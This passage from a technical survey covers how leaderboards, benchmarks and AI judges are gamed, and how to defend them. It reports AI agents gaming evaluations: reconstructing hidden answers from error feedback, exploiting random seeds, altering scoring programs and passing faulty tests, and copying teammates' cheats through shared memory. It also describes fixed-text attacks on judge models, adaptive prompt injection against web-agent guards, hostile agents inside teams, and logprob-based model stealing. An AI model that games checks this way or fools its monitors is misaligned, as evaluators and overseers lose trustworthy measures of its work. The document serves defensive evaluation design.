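| 3 | 71.6% | 72% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 73% |

The participant cannot tell whether submission 2 was slightly better than submission 1 or much worse. This defeats the majority vote, because the participant needs to know whether each random list scored above or below half. Once a lucky list sets a record, nearly every later list gets the same reply. New records become rarer as the best score rises, so k random lists set only about log k records.

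The guarantee covers any strategy, not just this one. With high probability, the displayed score differs from the true accuracy of the participant's best submission so far by at most an amount proportional to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where "true accuracy" means accuracy on an unlimited supply of new items. On an ordinary leaderboard the majority vote produces an error that grows as √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that error by ten, but raises the Ladder's limit by about a quarter at most.

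Other researchers had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately score more than about n² submissions on a test set of n examples if each submission may depend on earlier scores. The Ladder avoids this limit because it guarantees accuracy only for the score of the best submission so far.

Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, to see whether the Ladder would inconvenience honest participants. Only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. The competition had shown little overfitting, so this test is better evidence of how the Ladder affects honest participants than of how well it protects a leaderboard.

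A larger drawback is the number of items needed. By Zheng's rough calculation, a precision of ten percentage points takes about 1,000 items, and one point takes about a million. Few benchmarks have a million items, and a leaderboard that shows only steps of ten points is of little use. An organiser with 1,000 items can set a smaller margin, which held up against simple attacks in Zheng's simulations, but the guarantee no longer applies.

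### Attacks on the Ladder

The guarantee also assumes one account per participant. Zheng shows that with M accounts the error bound grows as the cube root of M. A participant who opens a new account for every submission always gets a fresh score, so the Ladder becomes an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest an alternative that compares each submission with the scores at every rank instead of with the participant's own record.

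Blum and Hardt also offered a version that sets the margin automatically. It requires an improvement larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across the n items, of the difference between the new submission's errors and those of the previous best. In Zheng's attack on this version, the participant starts with a list that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single 1 with a single 0 in each submission. If the swap corrects both answers, accuracy on 1,000 items rises by 0.2 percentage points. The two lists differ in only two places, so s is small and the required margin is only about 0.14 points. The leaderboard therefore reports the improvement, which a fixed margin of one point would have hidden.

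Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, attacked the Ladder on small medical datasets. One simulation used 1,000 possible predictors and 120 samples, about 40 of which the leaderboard scored. They shuffled the outcomes so that none of the predictors was useful. The attacker tried the predictors one at a time, kept the one that produced the last new record, then tried each of the others in combination with it, and kept adding predictors this way. After ten rounds and about 10,000 submissions, the Ladder displayed an error of around 0.4 for a model whose error on new data should have been close to 1. Blum and Hardt's guarantee is too loose to rule this out with so few scored samples.

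The team's remedy was to display an average over random resamples of the scored items, which makes it harder to see which predictor helped. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives another randomised version with a better guarantee, an error of order 1/n^0.4. For 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.025, compared with 0.046 for the original Ladder. The paper also describes a practical attack that badly biases the original Ladder but has no effect on the randomised one. Randomness helps less if participants can average it away by resubmitting.

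In *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022), the attacker bases new guesses on the scores of earlier ones, while the original attack used random lists. An organiser who tests a leaderboard only against random lists may therefore underestimate the leak.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) addresses the same problem for analysts who test many ideas on one dataset. The analyst can see a training set but not a *holdout* set, and asks questions such as how accurate a model is. An algorithm called Thresholdout calculates each answer on both sets. If the two results roughly agree, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the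 budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is four percentage points. If a model scores 82 per cent on the training set and 81 on the holdout, the analyst is told 82, and this doesn't count against the limit on answers. If a model has memorised its training data and scores 95 and 80, the analyst is told a number near 80 and has one fewer such answer left. Only ideas that fail on new data count against the limit, and according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of such ideas the method can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size.

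This suits a company that runs its staff's models on both the training and test sets. It suits an open competition less well, because the organiser receives only answers to the test questions and cannot check how the model did on its training data.

### Why most competitions show little overfitting

Public leaderboards may still be informative despite these attacks. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and were surprised to find "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

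The difference comes mainly from what people submit. Whitehill designed each submission to extract labels, and the majority vote uses unrelated lists, so every score adds new information. Ordinary participants submit trained models that resemble one another. In the photograph competition, the best submissions got mostly the same items wrong, so comparing their scores revealed little about the labels. Blum and Hardt add that participants who look only for clear improvements on their previous best in effect apply the Ladder to themselves.

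The possible gain also depends on the number of submissions and the number of scored items. The 200 teams in that competition made about nine submissions each, and the public leaderboard scored them on 3,600 items. Even a team that used all nine for a majority vote would have gained less than two percentage points over random guessing.

An average over many competitions can hide overfitting in individual ones. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, compares them with the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones. *Kaggle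 Chronicles* (2025) identifies competitions with large average gaps between public and private scores, though a gap can also occur because one part of the test set is harder.

Roelofs and colleagues therefore give good reason to trust a leaderboard that people use to check a few serious attempts, but much weaker evidence about an automated participant that submits hundreds of times and optimizes only for the score.

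### Picking the best of many variants

A participant can also inflate a score without learning any labels, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Between January and March 2025, the team identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

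If all the variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, the highest rating will still be above the true value, and the expected excess depends on the number of variants. The last column assumes a standard error of 11 points, roughly what the uncertainty intervals in the team's own Arena tests imply.

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In Arena points |
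|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Each variant gets separate votes, so the errors are roughly independent, as the calculation requires. On a benchmark with fixed questions, similar variants tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain is smaller.

To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. This is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a provider exploits that noise by publishing the higher rating.

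Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Here the provider may have picked a version that voters really preferred, and that part of the gain would remain in a new round of voting. It is hard to say how much of the gain in practice comes from real preference and how much from chance. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Both figures are well above what equally good variants would produce, so the simulation must assume real differences among the variants.

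Developers who test models privately collect visitors' prompts as well as ratings. When the team ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. It then trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks.

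Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena replied that any provider could already test as many as it liked if there was capacity. Equal access is fairer, but it lets every provider inflate its scores. The site is now called Arena, and its policy, updated in April 2026, requires a provider to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. Arena also removes a model that does not become public within two weeks of its score. These conditions stop a provider from advertising one model with another's rating, but they do not correct for the inflation that comes from testing several models and choosing the one that scored highest, partly by luck.

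### Agents that work out hidden answers

An AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, can make hundreds of submissions. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's research group Seed, gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The agents work in one container and submit to a judge in another, which holds the hidden tests and returns scores or other feedback. While the benchmark was being built, several agents used that feedback in ways the developers had not intended.

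In one task, the agent had to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the judge returned the size of the error for each test case. Suppose a case has a single hidden number. If a submission of 0 is off by 3 and a submission of 1 is off by 2, the hidden number is 3. The real task was probably more complicated, since the agent made more than 400 submissions, but the agent treated the errors as equations in the same way and reconstructed the hidden values. It submitted them as a table and scored 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

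Other agents took advantage of chance. One agent, writing a program to play the game NetHack, removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. It averaged 484 points over 311 submissions, but its best score was 1,501. In a task with a simulated walking robot, the judge always used the same episode. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 others.

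ByteDance revised or excluded the affected tasks. It also made feedback less detailed where it could reveal hidden values, limited the number and frequency of submissions, and tested tasks that involve chance on several hidden seeds. The benchmark's main results still plot each agent's best score so far, which can rise through repeated attempts alone. But ByteDance found that one continuous run scored higher than independent restarts, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

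It is unclear how common this behaviour is. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. Their list of ways an agent can earn a misleading score includes using error messages or repeated scores as an oracle. The table breaks down the 352 misleading runs in the audits with complete coverage.

| What the agent or the scoring relied on | Runs |
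|---|---|
| A published answer | 303 |
| Hidden files or settings the agent could read | 36 |
| A predictable pattern in how the task was generated | 7 |
| A flaw in the scoring program | 6 |
| Feedback from the evaluator | 0 |

The team's only example of the last kind is the fluid-flow task from *EdgeBench*, where the shortcut added 0.835 to the score. An agent can exploit feedback only if the benchmark lets it submit repeatedly and returns something about the hidden answers. In at least one of the audited benchmarks, AutoLab, no task did, so the zero does not show that agents rarely exploit feedback. The team also rates this kind of shortcut as hard to detect, because the submitted code can look normal. But the other rows suggest that, on most current benchmarks, an organiser should look for published answers and readable files before worrying about scores.

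### Keeping the test set away from the agent

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, tested whether agents could improve the best published models on scientific benchmarks, and tried to remove any opportunity for the agents to game the evaluation. In a pilot, they gave an agent the original papers, code and data for 12 tasks and asked it to raise the score. It gamed the evaluation in five of them, for example by reporting results for a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose settings, or changing the scoring program.

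The main study divided the work among three agents. The first improves the model and has access only to training and validation data. A separate evaluation agent then runs the submitted model on the test set. A third agent reads the record of the run and looks for misconduct. The first agent can still overfit to the validation data, but that would tend to lower its test score.

The study covered 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks, and the auditing agents flagged no runs. This result is more convincing than a single clean audit because three different agents rechecked half of the runs, and the auditors caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. However, the team had also repaired data splits, written standard scoring scripts and checked every task by hand, which removed many of the ambiguities that the pilot agent had exploited. The result therefore does not show how much the separation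 itself contributed.

Claude Opus, the best agent on average, improved on the published results by 10.4 per cent. The claim of improvement on every benchmark is weaker because it relies on the best result from four agents on each one. The smallest gain, 1.1 per cent on a protein benchmark, might partly reflect that selection.

Keeping a test secret does not make up for it checking too little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, wrote new tests for programs that had already passed five coding benchmarks, and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. Of 4,487 passing attempts, 34.4 per cent violated a requirement of the task. In one, the agent had to produce a smaller compressed file and cut off the end, which corrupted the file but passed a test of its length. Writing tests after submissions close also helps an organiser because no earlier score can have revealed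 anything about those tests.

### Rules for an organiser

Organizers should decide the final ranking on items that have never contributed to any score a participant has seen. If the test set grows during a competition, they should leave the old items out of the final ranking.

A leaderboard should return one overall score rather than an error for each case, and should use accuracy rather than log-loss where the task allows it. The score should have no more decimals than its standard error justifies. For accuracy on 1,000 items, that error is up to 1.6 percentage points, so whole percentages are enough.

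Organizers should limit submissions for the whole competition as well as for each day, and base the total on the number of scored items. When the number of submissions, k, is small compared with the number of scored items, n, a majority vote over random lists raises the displayed accuracy by about √(k/n)/π. Forty submissions add two percentage points if the leaderboard scores 10,000 items and more than six if it scores 1,000. Participants with better methods may gain more, so these figures can justify refusing a higher limit but can't prove that a lower one is safe. Organizers should count submissions per person or team, because participants could otherwise get around the limit by opening more accounts.

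If participants need frequent feedback, the organiser can use the Ladder with a fixed margin, or let them score themselves on a validation set whose labels they already have. To track an agent's progress, the organiser can score its work at intervals without showing it the results, as *EdgeBench* does.

Operators should ask each participant how many variants they tested, publish all the scores, and retest the chosen variant on new items or with new votes. The second score isn't inflated by the luck that helped the variant win the first time. For tasks that involve chance, operators should fix the number of runs in advance and report the average.

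Benchmark operators should run the scoring program where an agent cannot read or change it, and keep a record of every submission and reply. Before opening a benchmark, they should test how far a capable agent can raise its score when it has the feedback but not the material it would need to solve the task.

Leaderboard organizers can also score every serious entry on a random set of items held back from the leaderboard and compare the two results. With 1,000 items in each set and an accuracy around 70 per cent, chance alone produces a gap of more than four points about one time in 20. The majority vote over 400 random lists would produce a gap of 19 points.

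## Reviewing systems in which agents judge one another

AI agents that work as a team often score one another, and earlier scores help select the material that later agents work from. Suppose a company uses agents to maintain its software. A proposer writes a change, a critic lists its faults, and a judge model (a language model that scores other models' work) accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the proposer may try again. The system stores each change and its verdict in a shared memory, which other agents read before starting their own tasks.

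A reviewer can start by drawing a box for each agent, for the shared memory and for anyone outside who supplies material, and then an arrow for every message that contains an assessment. Beside each arrow the reviewer notes whether the message contains a verdict, a score or a reason, and how often the recipient may try again. For the software team, the list of arrows might look like this:

| From | To | What passes | What can follow |
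|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Proposer | A list of faults | The proposer revises the change |
| Judge | Proposer | Verdict, score, reason | The proposer resubmits, up to the retry limit |
| Judge | Shared memory | "Accepted" or "rejected" | Any agent that reads the memory can copy the change |
| Judge | Outside contributor | Verdict, perhaps a reason | The contributor sends a new version |
| Coordinator | All agents | A rating of each agent | An agent changes its behaviour to raise its rating |

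The drawing should also include indirect routes, because a contributor who never receives the verdict can still see whether the change appears in the next release.

The risk depends on who receives the judge's replies. An outsider may use them to get bad work accepted. One of the agents may be hostile, because a third party supplied it or someone broke into the machine it runs on. Even if nobody is hostile, the team may drift towards whatever the judge accepts. The reviewer has to check each possibility separately, since a rule that follows the majority can stop one hostile agent but not a shortcut that most of the team has copied.

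### An outsider submits work to a judge

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, measured how far someone can raise a judge model's score by changing only the submission. They had a small model write deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation and mathematics, confirmed by hand that they were poor, and applied 15 attacks. The judge either scored an answer from 1 to 10 or chose between it and a good reference answer.

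The strongest attack adds fixed text to the answer and needs no feedback. On translation, it succeeded in 94.55 per cent of the scoring cases and 51.06 per cent of the comparisons. The first figure sounds worse than it is, because an attack on a score counts as a success whenever

(change in score) / 10 − (change in measured quality)

is above zero. A separate program measures the quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If the added text lowers the measured quality by 0.05 and the judge's score stays the same, the attack counts as a success although it gained nothing. The comparisons are a stricter test, since the judge has to fail to choose the better answer, but they include mistakes that the judge would have made anyway.

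The average change in score is more useful to a reviewer than the success rate. Across seven attacks, the average change was equivalent to 1.2 points out of ten for GPT-5 and 2.6 for the open model gpt-oss-120B. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5 about 83 per cent of the time, so many of the successful ones must have changed the score only slightly. Such small changes would matter most for submissions just below the pass mark.

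In the comparisons, attacks that used the judge's replies to guide a search were less reliable than the attack that used fixed text. Each search was limited, so a longer one might do better. Still, an operator can't stop the fixed-text attack by hiding the score.

The judge's instructions greatly affected how often it failed. Under one attack, the open model Mistral-7B failed 37.5 per cent of the time with a plain prompt and 96.25 per cent with a more elaborate one. The team then changed the elaborate prompt one part at a time to make it more robust, which reduced Mistral's failure rate to 14.17 per cent. The paper says the new prompt consistently beats the existing ones, but for OpenChat-3.5, the model used in the tuning, the average failure rate over three attacks rose from 2.08 to 6.11 per cent. An operator therefore has to test a prompt on the judge that will use it.

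Effective defences had serious drawbacks. Splitting the submission into unusual tokens cut the attack success rate from about 60 to 17 per cent, but left the judge with only 30 per cent of its normal usefulness. A second language model that screened submissions cut the rate to 27 per cent but also rejected a third of the honest ones. Adding warnings to the judge's prompt had little effect on honest scores but did not reduce the attack success rate. The attackers did not know which defence they faced, so these results may overstate how well the defences work.

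The team also tested one flawed answer on a judging service run by Alibaba. Known attacks barely changed its scores, and a search guided by the returned scores produced no stable gain. When the team padded the answer with irrelevant text, the overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length. On a second version of the service, some lengths lowered it to about 1. The problem looks more like poor handling of long inputs than scores that reveal too much to an attacker, but this evidence comes from a single answer.

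### Explanations from a guard model

An attacker may learn what to change from a guard model's explanations of its decisions. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The attacker controls a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice but has a button that leads to a harmful destination. An attack succeeds if the agent downloads a file, types into a fake sign-in page or grants a permission before the defence intervenes.

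The fixed attack used the same pop-ups against every defence. The adaptive attacker could revise each page for up to ten rounds, guided by the defence's explanation or full response. Where the defence was only a change to the agent's prompt, the attacker saw the agent's responses and actions instead. The team tested each defence on 180 pages, running each page three times. The table shows some of the success rates as percentages.

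| Defence | Agent that reads page elements: fixed | Adaptive | Agent that sees only screenshots: fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| SnapGuard (checks screenshots) | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| ICD (adds examples to the agent's prompt) | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| WARD-2B (a trained detector) | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
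| Average of all defences tested | 81.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 | 91.9 |

Explanations contributed little to the adaptive attack's average success rate of 92 per cent, because most of the defences hardly stopped the fixed attack either. SnapGuard, the most informative case, raised nearly all its alarms through a check of how complex the screenshot looked, and its feedback included the measured values. The attacker therefore received something close to a numerical score, and success on the first type of agent rose by 65 percentage points.

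Even there, the explanations may not account for all of the attacker's success, since the adaptive attacker also knew the defence's design and had several attempts. A reviewer could isolate the effect of the explanations by giving the same attacker ones that the guard wrote about other pages, as the text equivalent of a random-signal control.

Hiding the explanations also has limited value if the attacker can run the same guard elsewhere. Pages developed against one agent had average success rates of 84 to 95 per cent against agents built on two other models and protected by the same defences. An operator who uses a publicly available guard should assume that attackers can run it themselves and read its explanations.

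Stronger guards blocked legitimate work. DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the first type of agent. Retraining WARD-2B on the attack pages reduced the fixed attack's success to zero, but the detector then flagged 39 per cent of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77 per cent for the other.

### A hostile agent inside the team

A hostile member can do more than an outsider, because it sends its answers straight to whoever combines the team's work. One defence is to give each agent a weight that depends on its record. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at a default credibility such as 0.5. After each question, a judge model gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1, and the system updates each agent:

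new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Here η sets the speed of learning, and the contribution measures how much the agent shaped the answer. The system can calculate an agent's contribution by checking how the reward changes when it adds that agent's answer to each possible subgroup. This is impractical when agents talk to one another, so a judge model reads the conversation and estimates the contributions. If η is 0.5 and the team gives a wrong answer with a reward of −1, the score of an agent with a contribution of 0.6 falls from 0.5 to 0.35, while that of an agent with a contribution of 0.1 falls only to 0.475.

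In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Credibility scores raised the accuracy of a team built on the open model Qwen2.5 from 65 to 75.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper describes gains of 6 to 30 percentage points across its benchmarks and models, but its results range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51. A plain majority vote did better than the credibility scores on GSM8K, apparently because the judge made mistakes in assigning credit for long calculations. The vote worked despite the hostile majority partly because honest agents sometimes persuaded hostile ones to give the right answer, which would not happen with a determined attacker.

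The defence depends on how good its judge is. When a much smaller model replaced GPT-4o mini as judge, accuracy on the same problems fell by 54 per cent. On 50 programming tasks, where even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, the team of agents solved 12 to 16 per cent with credibility scores, while a single agent had solved 32 per cent before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if a specialised judge is good enough to fix this, it might be simpler to have the judge do the task.

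The attack in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) avoids both the judge and the record of past answers. In the systems it targets, a manager agent sends each subtask to a group of ten agents and combines their replies. The attacker controls two of the ten and builds a surrogate of the whole system to test and improve their false replies. The real system receives only the finished replies, so its operator can't notice the attack from a run of failed attempts.

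The attack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time against common ways of combining replies when the attacker knew the honest replies, the method of combining them and the manager's model. It still worked without any of this knowledge, though keeping these details secret may reduce the damage. On news tasks, when the manager combined the replies by summarising them, the attacker could cause a wrong answer in 61 per cent of cases and a wrong answer of their choice in 49 per cent.

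The proposed defence, SecMAS, picks the reply that agrees best with the others. It converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar every pair is. If at most f of the m replies are hostile, a reply's score is the sum of its similarities to its m − f − 2 closest neighbours. Suppose there are ten replies, two of them hostile and identical, and f = 2, so each score is the sum of six similarities. If honest replies have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.6 to the hostile ones, an honest reply scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A hostile reply scores 1 for the other hostile reply and 5 × 0.6 for five honest ones, or 4.0 in total, so SecMAS picks an honest reply.

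SecMAS reduced the success of every attack to nearly zero, even when the attacker knew the rule and designed replies for it. The paper also proves a guarantee, but it is loose. With ten agents and two attackers, if every honest reply has a similarity to the truth of at least 0.95, the chosen reply's similarity is guaranteed only to be above about 0.49. If that minimum for honest replies drops to 0.90, almost nothing is guaranteed about the chosen reply.

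The experiments are therefore the better evidence, but they leave some gaps. SecMAS works only with an honest majority, so it would not cover the teams in which three of the five agents were hostile. It also measures how similar replies are in meaning, and a reply with one important number wrong can be very similar to a correct one. The attacker's chosen answers differed substantially from the truth, so the experiments did not test this kind of error.

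### Whether agents should see the ratings

In the credibility system, agents never see their contribution scores, "to prevent strategic gaming". The experiments do not compare visible ratings with hidden ones, but the update rule suggests how a hostile agent could exploit visible ratings. It could use its rating as an optimisation oracle, trying two ways of misleading the team and seeing which lowers its credibility less. It could also answer unimportant questions well until its rating was high enough for one harmful answer to decide the vote.

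Honest agents might use visible ratings to decide whom to believe, especially when hostile agents outnumber them. But the coordinator already weights the final answers, so hiding the ratings is a sensible default. The operator should also look for indirect ways agents could learn their rank. For example, one version of the credibility system arranges agents in a chain ordered by credibility and lets them talk only to their neighbours. An agent that recognises its neighbours may notice when its position changes.

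A reviewer can test whether seeing the ratings helps a hostile agent in a particular system by running the same agent with true ratings, shuffled ratings and no ratings, then comparing how often the team gives a wrong answer.

### Cheating without an attacker

A team of agents can go wrong in the same way even when every member is trying to do its job. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described *in-context reward hacking*, in which a deployed model games a measure by reacting to feedback, without further training. In one of their examples, an agent that writes social-media posts sees how its earlier posts performed and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

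Agents that share a memory can learn from one another's scores. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Writing code to pass the faulty test anyway counted as cheating.

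When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' previous submissions, which the system labelled as accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The cheat could spread without any agent trying to spread it, because the team as a whole carried out the four steps of an attacker's search: agents proposed programs, the tests scored them, the label marked those that passed, and the next agents started from those.

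The first cheat could also come from within the team. One third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

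Models differed widely. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The 94 per cent is not a general rate, because about four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6-luna and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of fault.

Rejecting cheats reduced copying, but the rate stayed far above that for agents working alone. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 94 per cent when cheats were not rejected. Other agents can still learn the method from a rejected entry. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

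The effect of a warning depended on its timing. When an honest agent used the team chat to point out the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the record had already accepted it. Handing over to a new agent helped more. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

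### Whether more rounds correct errors

Enough rounds of feedback might let a team correct such errors. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on single agents that make a plan, use a tool, read the result and revise the plan. Each agent had to assess a document in which an outsider had planted biased material, and its tools provided evidence against the bias.

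The first round of feedback removed 46 per cent of the biases, the second removed 13 per cent of those left, and the third removed 7 per cent of those still remaining. Out of 100 biased plans, 54 would still be biased after the first round, 47 after the second and 44 after the third. If every round had worked as well as the first, only 16 would still be biased after the third.

The team tested whether later rounds look weak only because the first round has already caught the easy cases. They forced the bias to survive the first round. If later rounds were just as capable, they would have caught the easy cases instead, and losing one of the three rounds would have raised the attack's final success by only about three points. It rose by 29.9 points, compared with 3.8 when the bias was forced to survive the third round.

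The bias seems to last because the agent keeps rereading its earlier reasoning. Attacks succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time when the agent saw its full history and 30.7 per cent when it saw only the task and the previous round. Evidence made a larger difference, with a success rate of 58.8 per cent when there was no contrary evidence and 18.3 per cent with all the available evidence. In a preliminary test of a defence, the team replaced the history after each round with a bare record of steps, tool calls and results. The success rate of its strongest attack fell from 82 to 35 per cent.

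These percentages come from single agents facing an outsider's material, so they may not apply to a team that has drifted by itself. But a shared memory also preserves earlier decisions for later rounds to reread, and there is no reason to expect more rounds alone to make a team correct itself.

### Choosing scores, retries and judges

The proposer needs the critic's reasons, but not the judge's, to improve its work. An operator can therefore let the critic explain faults freely and have the judge return only a verdict. The judge's scores and reasons can go to a log that staff can read. Outsiders should get the verdict and, where they need one, a general reason such as "missing information", without measurements or thresholds. Ratings of agents should go only to the coordinator.

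The shared memory should label work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, as Vaid recommends. Keeping rejected work out of the memory altogether is probably safer, because agents then cannot read and copy it, but Vaid leaves that to future research.

The operator should consider what each retry adds. A second round with new evidence, or with a fresh agent that receives the facts but not the earlier reasoning, is likely to be more useful than several rounds in one conversation. The limit for outsiders should be lower than the ten rounds that the web attackers had, and resubmitting the same material with small changes should not reset the count.

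A judge needs replacing when the work it accepts no longer satisfies anyone else. To check this, the operator can have people or a judge from a different developer regularly rescore a random sample of accepted work. If the gap between the two sets of scores grows, the agents have probably adapted to the first judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that retraining the judge alongside the agents may not help, since the two can settle on shared blind spots.

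Before a new judge takes over, the operator should test it, with its final prompt, on submissions known to be bad. The new judge should then rescore the shared memory, because work the old judge accepted will otherwise remain there for agents to copy.

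## Withholding, coarsening and randomising outputs

Once tests show that an output helps an attacker, the operator can remove it, restrict it or make it less accurate. Removal is the first choice because it leaves the attacker no number to guide the attack. The other measures are for outputs that honest users need.

### Removing the output

Customers who read only the verdict lose little when a provider removes the score. An attacker can still estimate a hidden probability, but only by counting answers. In the example of the tennis champion's headline, a new wording raised the probability of "Sports" from about 1.4 to 2.0 per cent. An attacker with logprobs can see the increase from one request per wording, but without them needs about 3,300 answers to each wording before the difference reaches twice its standard error. A token with a probability of one in a million would appear, on average,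 once in a million answers. Removal therefore hinders an attacker most at the start of a search, when the unwanted result is still very unlikely.

Other settings can make counting easier. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an interface reference page, lets a customer ask for up to 128 answers in one request, so 3,300 answers would take 26 requests. The customer pays for every answer, but an operator who limits requests should limit the number of answers too. The attacker may also switch to another signal, such as the model's comparisons in words.

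### Forbidding risky combinations

Developers use logit bias to make a model follow a required format, or to imitate fine-tuning without training. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest ways to prevent the theft of a model's final layer without removing logit bias completely.

One defence is to accept logit bias or logprobs in a request, but not both. "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" estimates that this makes its attack about ten times as expensive. The rule also affects honest users who need both. For example, a developer who uses logit bias to restrict answers to four categories can no longer see how confident the model was in its choice. An attacker can still recover the logits by using logit bias alone, both under this rule and under OpenAI's 2024 fix.

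Another suggestion is to replace logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not write. Carlini and colleagues write that this would prevent their attack, but that depends on how the service calculates its logprobs. If it calculates them after blocking, the remaining probabilities have to grow to fill the gap, and the attacker can measure the growth. Let a be the top token's logprob before the attacker blocks another token, and b its logprob afterwards. The blocked token's probability was

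p = 1 − exp(a − b)

In the headline example, blocking "Sports" would raise the logprob of "Art" from −0.028 to −0.014, which gives p = 1.4 per cent for "Sports". The paper uses the same effect to attack an interface that allows only a bias of 0 or −1. A block-list is therefore safe only if the service returns no logprobs or calculates them before blocking. Without logprobs, an attacker who always gets the most likely token can block each returned token in turn to learn the order of the tokens, but not their logits.

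Carlini and colleagues also describe changes to the model itself, such as adding a nonlinear step to the final layer or padding the hidden state with noise. Padding could make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. These changes hide the final layer but do nothing to stop an attacker from using logprobs to search for an unwanted answer.

### Returning fewer values

If the service returned only the top token's logprob, the attacker in the headline example could no longer track the logprob of "Sports". But the logprob of "Art" would still fall as other categories became more likely, which is enough for an attacker who will accept any wrong category. Returning fewer values therefore protects better against an attacker with a specific target. Honest users lose the alternatives, which they may need for autocomplete or for a classifier with many categories.

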